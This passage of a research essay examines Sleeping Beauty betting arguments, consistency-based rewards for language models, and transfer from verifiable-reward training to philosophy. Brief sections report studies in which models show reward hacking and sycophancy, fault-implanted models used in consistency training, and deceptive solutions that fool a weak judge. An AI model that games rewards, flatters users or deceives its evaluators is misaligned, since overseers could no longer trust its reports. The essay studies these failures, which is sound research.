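This seems to count against 1/2, but it depends on how Beauty evaluates a bet that she may accept twice. Suppose that at each awakening she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she follows CDT, she considers only the coupon in front of her. If she follows EDT, buying it is evidence that she also buys one at any other awakening, so she counts the gains and losses from both. The most she should pay is:

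| Her probability for heads | Under CDT | Under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | £0.67 | £0.80 |
| 1/2 | £0.50 | £0.67 |

For example, if the probability is 1/2 and the price is x, then under EDT the expected value of buying is 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 1.5x, which is positive for any price below £0.67.

R. A. Briggs showed in 2010 that, under some natural assumptions, Beauty is safe from sure loss in this kind of set-up if she gives heads a probability of 1/3 and follows causal decision theory (CDT), or gives it 1/2 and follows evidential decision theory (EDT). The other two combinations aren't safe. Both safe combinations lead to £0.67, so a checker that sees only her bets can't tell which one she is using.

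Other set-ups lead to different conclusions. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a variant in which followers of EDT face a sure loss whichever answer they give. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) starts from a game by James Shaw, who argues that under both CDT and EDT, people who answer 1/2 choose correctly in the game and people who answer 1/3 don't.

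Abramowitz tries to settle what probability Beauty should give heads by changing her aim to making her wealth grow as fast as possible over many repetitions. Each time she wakes, she can bet any fraction of her wealth at even odds. If she bets a fraction b on tails, one heads run and one tails run together multiply her wealth by (1 − b)(1 + b)², which is largest when b is 1/3. A standard betting formula recommends that fraction to someone who gives tails probability 2/3, so Abramowitz concludes that Beauty should give heads 1/3. But the formula assumes that each bet happens once. If Beauty gives heads 1/2 and remembers that she will bet twice after tails, she maximises the same expression and still bets a third of her wealth.

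### Does the dispute disappear once we state the aim?

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011), Stuart Armstrong thinks these results show that probability is the wrong tool here, and asks only what Beauty should do, given what she cares about. She uses the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, takes into account that she will make the same choice at her other awakenings, and picks the policy that best serves her aims.

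How much she should pay for the £1 coupon depends on how she values the awakenings. If she wants to maximise total profit, her expected profit at price x is 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so she should pay up to £0.67. If she treats the two awakenings as different people and cares about their average profit, it is 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so she should pay up to £0.50. We would expect these prices from people who answer 1/3 and 1/2 respectively, but Armstrong derives both without assigning any probability to today being Monday.

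Armstrong treats the Presumptuous Philosopher in the same way. A selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, since the winnings of distant copies are worth nothing to him. One who cares about everyone's total winnings should bet on the larger universe even if he could lose vastly more than he could win, because if that universe is real, far more philosophers win the same bet.

In the Doomsday case, Armstrong compares two coupons. One pays out if humanity survives, and the other pays out if an unrelated, equally likely event happens. Someone who cares about average welfare prefers the second, because a payout raises the average less when there are more people. With a 50% chance of survival and the two totals used earlier, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much to them. They therefore bet as if doom were near, even though they believe survival is as likely as not.

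A question that states the bets, the aims and how the choices are linked is better for training, because a program can check the answer and people who disagree about Sleeping Beauty can accept it.

But someone with no bet in mind may still want to know how likely humanity is to survive. Armstrong's method takes that probability as an input, and it uses the figure from before we considered our own place in history. Defenders of the Doomsday argument think this figure is out of date. Armstrong keeps 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty because Beauty would want to commit herself on Sunday to the best policy. Nobody existed before humanity to make such a commitment, so he also has to assume that how a situation came about shouldn't affect the decision, and people can reject that assumption.

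Kierland and Monton give another reason to keep belief separate from aims. Suppose that Beauty and her duplicate, if there is one, will each suffer pain in proportion to the error in their beliefs about the coin. Someone who wants to minimise total pain has a reason to make herself believe 1/3. Kierland and Monton think that 1/2 would still be the right thing to believe on the evidence, and that ethical and epistemic goals conflict here. Armstrong could reply that in cases like this there is no further fact about what to believe, but that is a philosophical position that calculating coupon prices can't establish.

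### What language models answer

The blogger who found that leading models favour one-boxing also asked them about Sleeping Beauty in early 2026. All seven, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, answered 1/3. They were generally more confident about this than about Newcomb's problem, though the blogger would have expected the reverse from people.

The test was informal. The blogger put both puzzles in one prompt, asked for the models' "personal" answers, and used Claude to summarise the replies. The blogger was logged into a personal account for two of the models, although anonymous attempts gave about the same results. Stated confidence varied with the wording, and Claude sometimes changed its answer to 1/2, with 55% confidence, after reading a series of posts that argued for it and discussing them with the blogger.

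Several of the explanations offered for one-boxing also apply here, including the possibility that the models are right. The blogger also suggests that 1/3 may be more common in the models' training text, particularly in online forums about decision theory, or easier to reach by reasoning in words. Training on simulations that count awakenings would also push models toward 1/3.

Also asking a model about the Presumptuous Philosopher would help separate some of these explanations. If it reaches 1/3 through SIA, it should agree with the philosopher, at odds of a trillion to one, but if it has only learned the popular answer to Sleeping Beauty, it might well agree with the physicists.

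## Consistency of probabilities and preferences as a reward

Asking a model about both Sleeping Beauty and the Presumptuous Philosopher can show that its answers don't fit together, even though philosophers disagree about each puzzle. The same kind of test, which needs no answer key, works for beliefs and preferences in general. A program asks related questions in separate conversations, so that the model can't adjust one reply to suit another. It then checks whether a single set of beliefs or preferences could produce all the replies, using constraints such as these:

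- "A and B" is no more probable than A, and no more probable than B.
- The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.
- Anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

### Beliefs that guarantee a loss

Let A be the claim that fish feel pain, and B the claim that fishing for sport is wrong. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.60 and "A and B" a probability of 0.70. If it treats these as fair prices for bets that pay $1, it will buy a bet on "A and B" for $0.70 and sell a bet on A for $0.60. It is then $0.10 down, and it can't recover the money:

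- If A and B are both true, it collects $1 and pays out $1, so it loses $0.10.
- If A is true and B is false, it collects nothing and pays out $1, so it loses $1.10.
- If A is false, neither bet pays, so it loses $0.10.

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution fits the stated probabilities.

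*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this theorem to measure inconsistency. The score is the largest profit per dollar staked that someone betting against the model could guarantee. In the fish example, two $1 bets guarantee $0.10, so the score is 0.05. That is also the smallest change that would make the answers consistent, since moving both to 0.65 changes each by 0.05. A program can compute the score for any finite set of questions if it is given their logical relations.

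*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a different measure, which penalises mistakes more heavily near 0 and 1. Suppose one model gives a claim and its negation probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Each pair should add up to 1 and misses by 0.10, but the penalties are about 0.010 and 0.057. The second model's 0.89 for the claim implies 0.11 for the negation, eleven times the 0.01 it gave.

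### Preferences that conflict

Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X might pay a cent for each of three swaps and end up with what they started with. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) suggests also testing a model's preferences by giving it a budget to spend at different prices.

Suppose a model has $100 to spend on helping farm animals. When helping a hen costs $1 and helping a pig costs $2, it helps 20 hens and 40 pigs. It could have helped 40 hens and 20 pigs for $80 and spent the rest on more animals, so it seems to prefer helping 20 hens and 40 pigs. But when the prices are swapped, it helps 40 hens and 20 pigs, although 20 hens and 40 pigs would now cost only $80. If helping more animals is always better, no ranking of the combinations fits both choices.

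The economist Sydney Afriat proved that any such choices that pass a test for conflicts of this kind are consistent with maximising a utility function. One way to score a conflict is by how much the budgets used in the comparisons must shrink before it disappears. Here they must shrink to 80% of their original size, so the penalty is 0.2.

### ACCoRD

Cooper and colleagues test consistency on philosophical and other conceptual questions with a benchmark called ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains). Language models wrote its nearly 14,000 constraints, which fall into 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. The researchers checked and approved 567 of them by hand, and only those count towards their index of conceptual reasoning, on which random guessing scores 0 and perfect consistency scores 100.

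In August 2026, the best models still scored well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would approach that score. Models had already nearly mastered the decision-theory calculations in the same index, each of which takes place within one answer. Consistency requires answers from separate conversations to agree.

Andrews and Sarkar found evidence that this separation matters. They asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a share price rising by more than a certain amount the next day. The answers were inconsistent when each question had its own conversation, but almost perfectly consistent when one prompt contained all 14. Adding an irrelevant remark to the separate prompts could make the inconsistency about ten times worse. One of the most disruptive remarks was a user saying that they knew little about forecasting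 but their gut feeling was 70%.

A training program should therefore ask its questions separately. It should also count a refusal as a failure, because otherwise a model could avoid contradicting itself by not answering. GPT-4 refused to give full answers to 18% of ACCoRD's items.

Some constraints also depend on disputed philosophical claims. "Eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat is permissible" look like a claim and its negation, but someone who thinks there are no moral facts will reject both. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" isn't transitive. A life may be better than one that is slightly more pleasant but much shorter, and if "better than" is transitive, a chain of such comparisons can lead to a ranking that seems absurd. A reward for transitive preferences would train a model to reject their view.

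### Training on consistency

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a model to reconcile conflicting forecasts. For each question, they generated several related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. GPT-5.1 forecast each separately, then the smaller model being trained read all the forecasts and their reasoning and revised the probabilities. Training gave about equal weight to penalties for errors about what happened, for violations of the logical constraints between questions, and for large departures from the original forecasts.

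On new questions, the average squared error fell by 9.3%, and the violations fell by 82–90%. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%. Consistency alone didn't ensure accuracy, since a language model without this training removed every violation but increased the error by 4%.

Philosophical questions rarely have outcomes to train on, so this method would usually reward a model only for becoming consistent while changing its answers as little as possible. Yuan and colleagues tried something similar by replacing each set of forecasts with the nearest consistent set, which reduced the error by 2.8%.

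More accurate models tend to be more consistent. Across the 15 models Andrews and Sarkar tested, rankings by consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But this may be because stronger models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one constraint, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate, or more consistent under other constraints.

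Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model rewarded only for its forecasts of real events. Training reduced its inconsistency, measured by the profit someone could make betting against it, by 15%, but made its answers about claims and their negations less consistent with each other.

### How to be consistent and wrong

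Absurd answers can be consistent, as we saw with the model that gave a probability near 1 to the claim that grass suffers. Dogmatic answers can be consistent too. If someone is certain about everything and their certainties don't contradict each other, no Dutch book can be made against them. A consistency reward would give the maximum score to a dogmatist who is certain that every living thing feels pain, and also to one who is certain that only humans do.

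A model can also pass many tests by giving uninformative answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything satisfies three of their ten constraints, but by their definitions it satisfies seven. For example, it passes the test for "A and B" because the probability it gives for "A and B" is no higher than the one it gives for A or for B. It fails the test that also includes the probability of B given A, because multiplying that by the probability of A should give the probability of "A and B", and half of 50% is 25%. This constraint was also among those that best tracked accuracy.

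Rewarding consistency can also train a model to change the wrong belief. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.60 that fish feel pain, and 0.30 that they feel pain and fishing for sport is wrong. A model that answers 0.60 and 0.70 is inconsistent, because a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. It could earn the full reward by lowering the second answer to 0.60, which would bring that answer closer to what the evidence supports, or by raising the first to 0.70, which would make its only accurate answer inaccurate.

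The design of the training can determine which of these happens. In a group-relative update, a program might hold one answer fixed and sample several answers to the other question. Fixing the first claim at 0.60 will reinforce lower answers to the second, while fixing the second at 0.70 will reinforce higher answers to the first. Fixing an answer therefore treats that belief as the more reliable one, though the designer may have chosen it for convenience.

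Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself when it answers the same question several times is riskier still. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes an experiment that treated the most common of 16 answers to a mathematics problem as the right one. At first this worked about as well as using the known correct answers, but after 150 steps training collapsed because the model had learned to give identical wrong answers.

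Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods of making a model's answers consistent across samples or differently worded prompts, using 108 models they had trained to have particular faults. The methods usually reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, such as confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. They suggest that consistency training tends to remove faults that appear only under some conditions and to strengthen stable ones. If so, a philosophical mistake that a model makes however the question is phrased would probably survive this kind of training.

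### What inconsistency still reveals

These problems show that consistency isn't enough, but an inconsistent set of answers always has something wrong with it. We can see this by comparing the original answers about fish with 0.65 for both claims. The table adds up the squared errors of the two answers:

| What is true | Answers of 0.60 and 0.70 | Answers of 0.65 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.250 | 0.245 |
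| A but not B | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Not A | 0.850 | 0.845 |

The consistent answers have a smaller total error in every case. For any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set does better whatever the truth is. So we know the original answers need changing, even if we never learn whether fish feel pain. The guarantee covers only the total error, so an individual answer can still get worse.

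Consistency tests may also detect problems that a weak judge would miss. In preliminary experiments, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) used a very small model to evaluate solutions written by GPT-5. Deceptive solutions fooled the small model when it judged them directly, but the honest solutions did better when the same model was used to score how well different solutions fit together.

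Consistency constraints apply even to contested questions without an answer key, and valid arguments can supply new constraints. Suppose a model is 90% sure that anything with moral standing can suffer, and 95% sure that no plant can suffer. There is then at most a 10% + 5% = 15% chance that at least one of these premises is false. Since the premises imply that no plant has moral standing, the model should be at least 85% sure of that conclusion. If it gives the conclusion only 60%, it must change at least one of the three answers to be consistent.

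A proof assistant can confirm that the argument is valid, so a program could produce many such constraints without needing a language model to judge whether they hold. Someone would still have to check that the formulas match the questions. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing constraints at random during training, or having a second model look for constraints that the model being trained is likely to violate. Either method would make it harder to pass by learning a trick for one type of question, but a model that kept its beliefs consistent while ignoring evidence would still pass.

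### Comparison with reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller sought when interpreting Lowe's argument, is best known as a method in ethics. John Rawls, who named it, meant adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they agree. For example, someone might believe that we should always do whatever saves the most lives, but also that a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. They have to revise the principle or accept that the surgeon may kill the patient.

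Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train models in a similar way in *Self-CTRL*. They ask a model to describe how it handles a certain kind of request, and separately give it a request of that kind. In one case, the model claimed that it wouldn't respond to requests that invoked stereotypes, but agreed to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers. The reward is higher when the stated rule matches the behaviour, and training can change either one.

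Changing the stated rules to match the model's behaviour made them more accurate, and another model could then use them to predict refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%. Changing the behaviour to match the rules instead reduced the failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. The reward measures only whether the rules and behaviour match, so researchers have to decide whether they want a model that describes its bad behaviour accurately or one that behaves better. Language models judged whether each response followed the stated rule, so this part of the experiment didn't use a verifiable reward.

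In reflective equilibrium, people make that decision by considering which belief they have better reasons to keep. Many are more confident that the surgeon must not kill the patient than they are in any general principle about saving lives. But the philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making our moral convictions coherent doesn't make them credible if they weren't already. Defenders reply that we should start with judgements made calmly and with knowledge of the facts, and test them against the best arguments for rival theories.

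A developer could imitate part of this by fixing the answers a model reaches after long reasoning and training its quick answers to agree with them. That would help only if the longer reasoning led to better answers, which a consistency check can't establish.

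## How far training on checkable problems carries over

Training a model on valid arguments and decision-theory calculations would be worth little to philosophy unless the model also got better at noticing missing premises and raising objections in work that no program can check. Researchers have mostly tested easier kinds of transfer, such as from puzzles to mathematics.

### From one checkable subject to another

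In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of more than 100 programs that each generate one type of problem and check the answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one category of problems at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic problems, which involve step-by-step procedures, raised its accuracy in algebra from 24% to 53% and in geometry from 1% to 23%. Training on logic raised its accuracy on problems about networks from 20% to 29%, but slightly lowered its score on games. Training on algebra lowered its score by about 2 points on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text.

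Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found larger losses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming or puzzles. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 56% to 68%. But training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, cut the model's average score on two programming tests from 67% to 30%.

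That happened to the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. A version that had been trained to follow them lost only about 2 points in programming from the same training. But after training on logic-grid puzzles with a fixed layout, that version's score on Countdown fell from 24% to 2%.

Some of these changes have little to do with reasoning. After Li and colleagues trained the base model on programming, it began formatting its answers to other problems in ways that kept the checking program from finding them. Formatting can also account for gains, since a model that scores 1% in geometry may be able to solve more problems than that but present its answers badly.

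Varied training seems to carry over better. Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, trained a model on seven types of puzzle, first separately and then together. The model initially averaged 44.5% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training on a single type of puzzle raised that average by 0.4 to 2.3 points for six of the types and lowered it by about half a point for the other. Training on all seven together raised it to 48.2%. These differences are small, and some of the benchmarks have few questions. On one, a rise from 13% to 20% came from two more correct answers out of 30.

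Mathematics, the usual subject for this training, may be one of the worst for improving a model's performance in other subjects. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six subjects, using the same amount of training for each. Training on questions about tables of data improved a model's accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics improved it by 5.0. Training on a mixture of all six beat training on any one of them. A developer would therefore do better to mix formal philosophy with other subjects than to train on it alone.

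The choice of reward also affects what carries over. Chen and colleagues rewarded one version of their model for valid steps as well as right answers, and another only for right answers. On logic problems harder than any in training, the first version gave both valid reasoning and a right answer 56% of the time, compared with 12% for the second. Their accuracy differed much less, at 92% and 87%.

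### Puzzles and hard mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tested transfer over a longer distance. They took a 7-billion-parameter model and trained it further on four kinds of puzzle, with no mathematics problems at all. The model couldn't solve the puzzles at first, so it began by imitating correct solutions from a DeepSeek model. Reinforcement learning with a checking program followed. The researchers then gave it 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each:

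| Training so far | Attempts that succeeded | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None on puzzles | 1.5% | 16% |
| Imitation | 2.7% | 23% |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual solutions | 3.2% | 36% |

Practice on puzzles let the model solve mathematics problems it had not solved before (last column). A mathematician who can check answers could run the model 32 times and keep an answer that works. The middle column is more relevant to philosophy, because someone with 32 essays would still have to work out which was good. The score in that column rose by only 1.7 points, 1.2 of which came from imitation.

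The researchers also classified the steps in the model's reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model calculate and check for longer stretches, but on the mathematics problems the model proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and abandoned a failing approach 80% less often. The researchers' bonus, which rewarded correct solutions whose reasoning the model would have been unlikely to produce before reinforcement learning, restored much of this behaviour. Philosophers often work by trying out a position and giving it up, so a developer training on formal philosophy would want to watch for the same decline.

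### From formal arguments to informal ones

The closest experiment to the one philosophers would want concerns what logicians call defeasible reasoning, in which further information can defeat an argument. Suppose fish avoid things that injure them, which suggests that they feel pain. Learning that the avoidance is a reflex would undercut that argument, but learning that the fish later stay away from the place where they were hurt might restore it. Ordinary philosophical debate is much closer to this kind of reasoning than to proof.

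*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) generates problems of this kind in symbols. Each contains premises, rules, conflicts between arguments and priorities among them, and a program computes which claims survive. In some tasks, the model must analyse the situation, for example by finding where the support for a claim fails. In others, it must propose a change, such as adding an argument that defeats a claim, and the program applies the change and checks the result.

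Training on these problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on new ones from 20% to 53%. Its success rate at constructing attacks, defences and other changes rose from 24% to 80%, but at analysis it rose only from 16% to 27%.

Very little of this carried over to thirteen other benchmarks, where the changes ranged from −0.8 to +5.4 points. The model gained between 1 and 2 points on three tests of defeasible reasoning in ordinary language, though on one this was partly because more of its answers were readable. It lost 2 points on a set of questions about reasoning with exceptions and priorities. Another test checks whether a model withdraws a conclusion when new evidence undermines it. The model almost never did so before or after training.

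The largest gain, 5.4 points, was on difficult science questions, but much of it came from the model running out of space less often. On the questions both versions finished, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Deveci and colleagues trained one model once, so a larger model or a different mixture of problems might do better. But a model that learned to build a successful counterargument in symbols four times out of five barely improved in everyday language.

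Two older results also suggest that skill in mathematics doesn't automatically bring skill in argument. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 whether sentences in researchers' replies to peer reviewers agreed with the reviewer, disputed the point or did neither. It was right 49.5% of the time. A much smaller model did better after training on such tasks but, unlike o3, it had seen how the data set's creators distinguished the categories.

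*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) found that letting a model reason at length before rating a philosophical argument didn't usually bring its ratings closer to those of experts. This is limited evidence about whether training on checkable problems carries over to philosophy, because a model keeps the effects of that training even when its reasoning is turned off.

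### Separating the prompts from the reward

All these tests had set answers. To learn whether checkable training also helps with open-ended requests, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts and the rewards separately. A model trained on mathematics using a verifier and a model trained on chat using a reward model differ in both, so comparing them would not show whether the prompts or the rewards caused a difference in results.

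Each training run started from a 4-billion-parameter base model and used 5,000 prompts, which were either competition mathematics problems, web questions on many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which checked the final answer, or from a reward model, which was not given a known answer. Everything else about the training was nearly the same across runs.

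The researchers tested mathematical ability with MATH500 and conversational ability with AlpacaEval 2. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares each response with one from a reference model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for response length.

| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
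| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

In mathematics, a model trained on chat requests with no answer key scored within a point of one trained on mathematics with a verifier. The verifier-trained model had a clearer lead only on the hardest competition problems, 14.3% to 11.7%.

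The conversation scores suggest that training on checkable problems helped with open-ended work, since practice on mathematics alone raised the score from 4.3 to 29.9. Part of that gain may have come from learning to give complete, orderly answers, which a base model often doesn't do. Examples of chat alone weren't enough, because imitating 5,000 conversations lowered the model's score to 2.6.

The second conclusion is that this help levelled off early. Replacing the mathematics with questions on many subjects added only 5 points. Another team had trained a model with the same verifier on 46 times as many web questions, and that model scored 30.3. The team used its own training method, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no sign that more checkable problems would have closed the gap. With chat prompts and a reward model, the score rose from 34.8 after training on 1,000 prompts to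 46.4 after 3,000 and 61.2 after 5,000, though the larger runs also had more training steps.

The size of these effects depends on the judge. When Yin and colleagues used a different language model to compare the responses, the mathematics-trained model scored 8.9 and the chat-trained model 21.9. The order stayed the same, but they left the untrained model out of this comparison, so we don't know how much of the gain from mathematics training would remain under the stricter judge.

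Preference in chat also differs from philosophical quality. A judge comparing replies to everyday requests will tend to favour clear, complete and helpful ones, but such a reply can still use a key word in two senses or leave out the best objection to the view it defends. So the score of 61.2 doesn't show that training on chat would make a model a better philosopher than training on formal problems would.

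A reward aimed more directly at moral argument can also go wrong. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used the solver Z3 to confirm that the two duties in each, as formalised, could not both be met. A small model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for those it judged best. They used the formal check to select the dilemmas, not to score the arguments.

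After this training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on ambiguous cases 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But the model accepted the assumptions in users' questions more often, and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

### Could verifiable rewards make philosophy worse?

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an online essay, suggests that heavy training on checkable answers may damage the abilities philosophers need. A model might produce fewer distinct ideas, guess when it should admit ignorance, and answer questions it should challenge.

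The worry about ideas starts from a finding in mathematics and programming that training can raise a model's average success rate while leaving it unable to solve some problems it used to solve occasionally. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 5%, and training changes these rates to 95% and zero. The average success rate rises from 27.5% to 47.5%. But with 32 attempts, the original model had a 1 − 0.95³² = 81% chance of solving the second problem at least once, and the trained model will never solve it.

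Some researchers have found this pattern in real models, while others have found that longer training lets models solve new problems. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both results. When training mixes easy and hard problems, the model improves mostly on those it could already solve. Hard problems do the most to extend what it can solve, but long training on them makes it forget how to solve easier ones. This forgetting can outweigh the gains in a familiar subject, but the model has less to forget in an unfamiliar one.

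In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage of training at which diversity disappears. They used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage, and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

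| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation | Preference training | Verifiable rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Versions trained only by reinforcement learning | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity came from imitation and preference training, which is evidence against blaming verifiable rewards. But the Think version was trained to imitate two other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with verifiable rewards. It may have inherited some of their narrowness, although Karouzos and colleagues think the problem was having only two teachers. Verifiable rewards also reduced diversity more on some tasks than the averages suggest. On school mathematics, they reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37%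 of the base model's.

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, so the loss isn't always bad. On one programming test, only 38% of the loss remained when the researchers compared only correct answers. The measure also doesn't count ideas. Two essays on free will could make different arguments in similar sentences, or the same argument in very different words.

The worry about guessing comes from how programs usually score answers. If a right answer gets 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" get 0, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, saying "I don't know" seven times and guessing correctly once. The group-relative update gives the guess an advantage of about +2.65 and each "I don't know" about −0.38, which trains the model to guess.

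The essay cites figures showing that o3 invented answers to factual questions about people 33% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards.

A different scoring rule would remove the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and admitting ignorance scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) on average. Guessing is then better than admitting ignorance only when p is above 50%. A developer can raise that threshold by increasing the penalty for wrong answers.

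Philosophers often make progress by rejecting a question, and a model rewarded only for answering gets no practice at that. Nobody seems to have measured whether this training makes models more likely to accept a question without challenging it. The essay suggests testing them with questions such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he didn't) or which moral theory is correct.

Formal problems can give a model some practice at noticing flawed questions. For example, a question about what evidential decision theory recommends may leave out a probability that the theory needs. A model could show that the question has no single answer by filling the gap in two ways that lead to different recommendations, and a program could check both. Logic puzzles whose correct answer is "unknown" reward a similar skill. This training would teach a model to spot missing information, but not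 to recognise that a question rests on a confused concept.

The essay also defends training with verifiable rewards. Research involves holding a long argument together and checking its steps, and much of models' ability to do this comes from that training. The training may also make some ideas less likely without removing them, in which case asking many times, or asking for several different answers, would bring them back.

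Yin and colleagues' results on the order of training are mixed. A model trained on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat scored 48.8 on one conversation test, compared with 61.2 for a model trained only on chat, but it did slightly better than the chat-only model on a second test. Training on mathematics after chat lowered the score on the first test from 61.2 to 52.2. So checkable training lowered some conversation scores, but it didn't prevent the model from improving at open-ended work afterwards.

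### Comparing checkpoints

If training with verifiable rewards does make models worse at philosophy, an earlier version of a model could be better at it than the finished one. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* proposes that AI companies save a copy, or checkpoint, before and after each major kind of training and compare them. Philosophers would grade the best of many attempts by each version, giving more weight to the reasoning than to the conclusion. They would check whether the model noticed a trap in the question, weighed alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. If an earlier version did better, a company could develop it separately for conceptual work.

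Outside researchers could begin by giving philosophical questions to the 13 versions of Olmo 3 that Karouzos and colleagues compared on tasks that included stories and contested topics. But a model with 7 billion parameters may be too weak for researchers to infer much about the best models from the results.

The comparison would also be hard to interpret. Companies often mix the kinds of training instead of doing them in sequence, and successive versions differ in their data as well as their rewards. Even a version never trained on verifiable rewards may have learned to imitate models that were.

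Earlier versions may also have good ideas but express them badly. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing test, the versions trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons with it. The Think and Instruct versions won more than 97% of theirs, although their stories were much more alike. Philosophers might similarly prefer a polished essay with a familiar argument. Having one model rewrite all the essays in the same style before grading would reduce this problem, provided it didn't also improve the arguments.

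### When the problems become too easy

Even if the training does no harm, the supply of useful problems shrinks as the model improves. The best model already gets 98% of DTBench's calculations right, which leaves few mistakes to learn from. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, 57% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one mistake, but at 99.9%, fewer than 1% will.

Making the problems harder is usually better than enlarging the groups. Larger groups would include more mistakes, but each extra answer takes computing time, and a single mistake among many right answers produces only a weak update. In one of Stojanovski and colleagues' experiments, a model had to spell words backwards, and the program lengthened the words whenever the model's success rate passed 70%. The model learned faster than one that practised on words of every length from the start, and ended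 up better even on the longest words. Deveci and colleagues' program similarly favours types of problem that the model solves about half the time.

The same approach works for decision theory and anthropic puzzles. A generator could add a second predictor with a different accuracy, or ask for the exact number of awakenings at which a bet stops being worthwhile. These changes mostly lengthen the arithmetic, though, and the best models would probably master them quickly.

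Formalised philosophical theories should last longer as a source of problems. A program could drop axioms from Zalta's theory of objects, as researchers did with Gödel's argument, and test which theorems still follow. These problems could include open questions, because checking a proof or a countermodel doesn't require an answer key. One model could also write invalid arguments that look valid, and earn a reward when a second model finds a countermodel about half the time. The first model might learn to write long, confusing formulas instead of subtle ones, so the program would need to limit their length.

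Problems can also be too hard for a model to learn from. In Deveci and colleagues' experiment, the model earned a reward in 1 of 2,480 attempts at one type of problem and never learned to solve it. For such problems, the developer would have to start with easier versions or worked examples. Nguyen and colleagues' findings also suggest keeping some easy problems in the mixture so that the model doesn't forget how to solve them.

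### The experiment that is missing

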